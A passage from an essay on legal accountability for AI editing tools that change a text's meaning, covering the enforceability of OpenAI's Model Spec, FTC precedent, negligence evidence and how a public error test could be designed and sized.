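A user who sued over version B could not rely on the Model Spec alone. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI says the document describes behaviour it is working toward and admits that its models do not yet fully reflect it. A court would probably read the document as a goal rather than a contractual promise. OpenAI can also change the text at any time. In the October revision, it lowered the rule on controlling side effects from a level that nobody could override to one that users can override.

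Statements about the company's own conduct are easier to enforce. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* distinguishes the model's behaviour from "public commitments" about how the company trains and deploys it. One commitment is that in products such as ChatGPT, OpenAI will never use hidden instructions to intentionally compromise objectivity. Another is that it intends to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue. If internal documents showed that OpenAI had secretly done the opposite, the FTC could treat these statements as deceptive. Under American law, a company can also commit fraud by misstating its present intentions.

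The FTC has enforced voluntary statements before. In the 1990s few American companies had to publish a privacy policy, but the FTC could hold a company to any policy it did publish. The agency's first internet privacy case, against the web host GeoCities in 1998, alleged that the company had misrepresented how it used people's information. But under this approach a company can avoid liability by promising less. Legislators could prevent that by requiring every vendor of an editing tool to publish a rule about changes of meaning, along with its test results.

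Published guidelines could also matter in a negligence case. A company's own standards do not create a legal duty, but American courts often let juries consider them as evidence of what care was reasonable and practical. A vendor whose guidelines forbid substantive edits would struggle to argue that version C was unforeseeable.

### Could a test set the standard?

OpenAI already measures how well its models follow the Model Spec, using tests that Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. A legislature might go further and require editing tools to reach a minimum score on a public test. Liu and colleagues' stance preservation rate is an obvious candidate because it is a single number that is easy to understand.

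The test would be a poor legal standard on its own because it does not cover proofreading, translation or transcription. A vendor could also raise its average score while making some results worse, as happened with GPT-5.4. And because the test is about opinions on public policy, a tool could get a perfect score and still change "not" to "now" in a review.

A better test would start from real drafts and count the errors that matter most. Testers could run thousands of complaints, letters and instructions through each of a tool's commands, and have people compare the negatives, numbers, names and claims in each draft with those in the output. Results should be reported separately for each command and language, since good results in English could hide serious problems in Vietnamese. Some drafts would have to stay secret so that vendors couldn't train their tools on them.

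The test would also have to be large. If a tool makes no serious errors in n test edits, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 edits with no serious errors, and showing a rate below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. Large vendors could easily afford this, and a regulator could run a shared test for small ones.

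Even a good test should not decide individual cases. A vendor whose tool passed could use the result as evidence of reasonable care, and one whose tool failed might have to stop calling it a proofreader. But a tool that makes one serious error in 10,000 edits will still make 100 a day if it makes a million edits a day. The affected users should be able to get a correction or a refund by showing the source text and the output.
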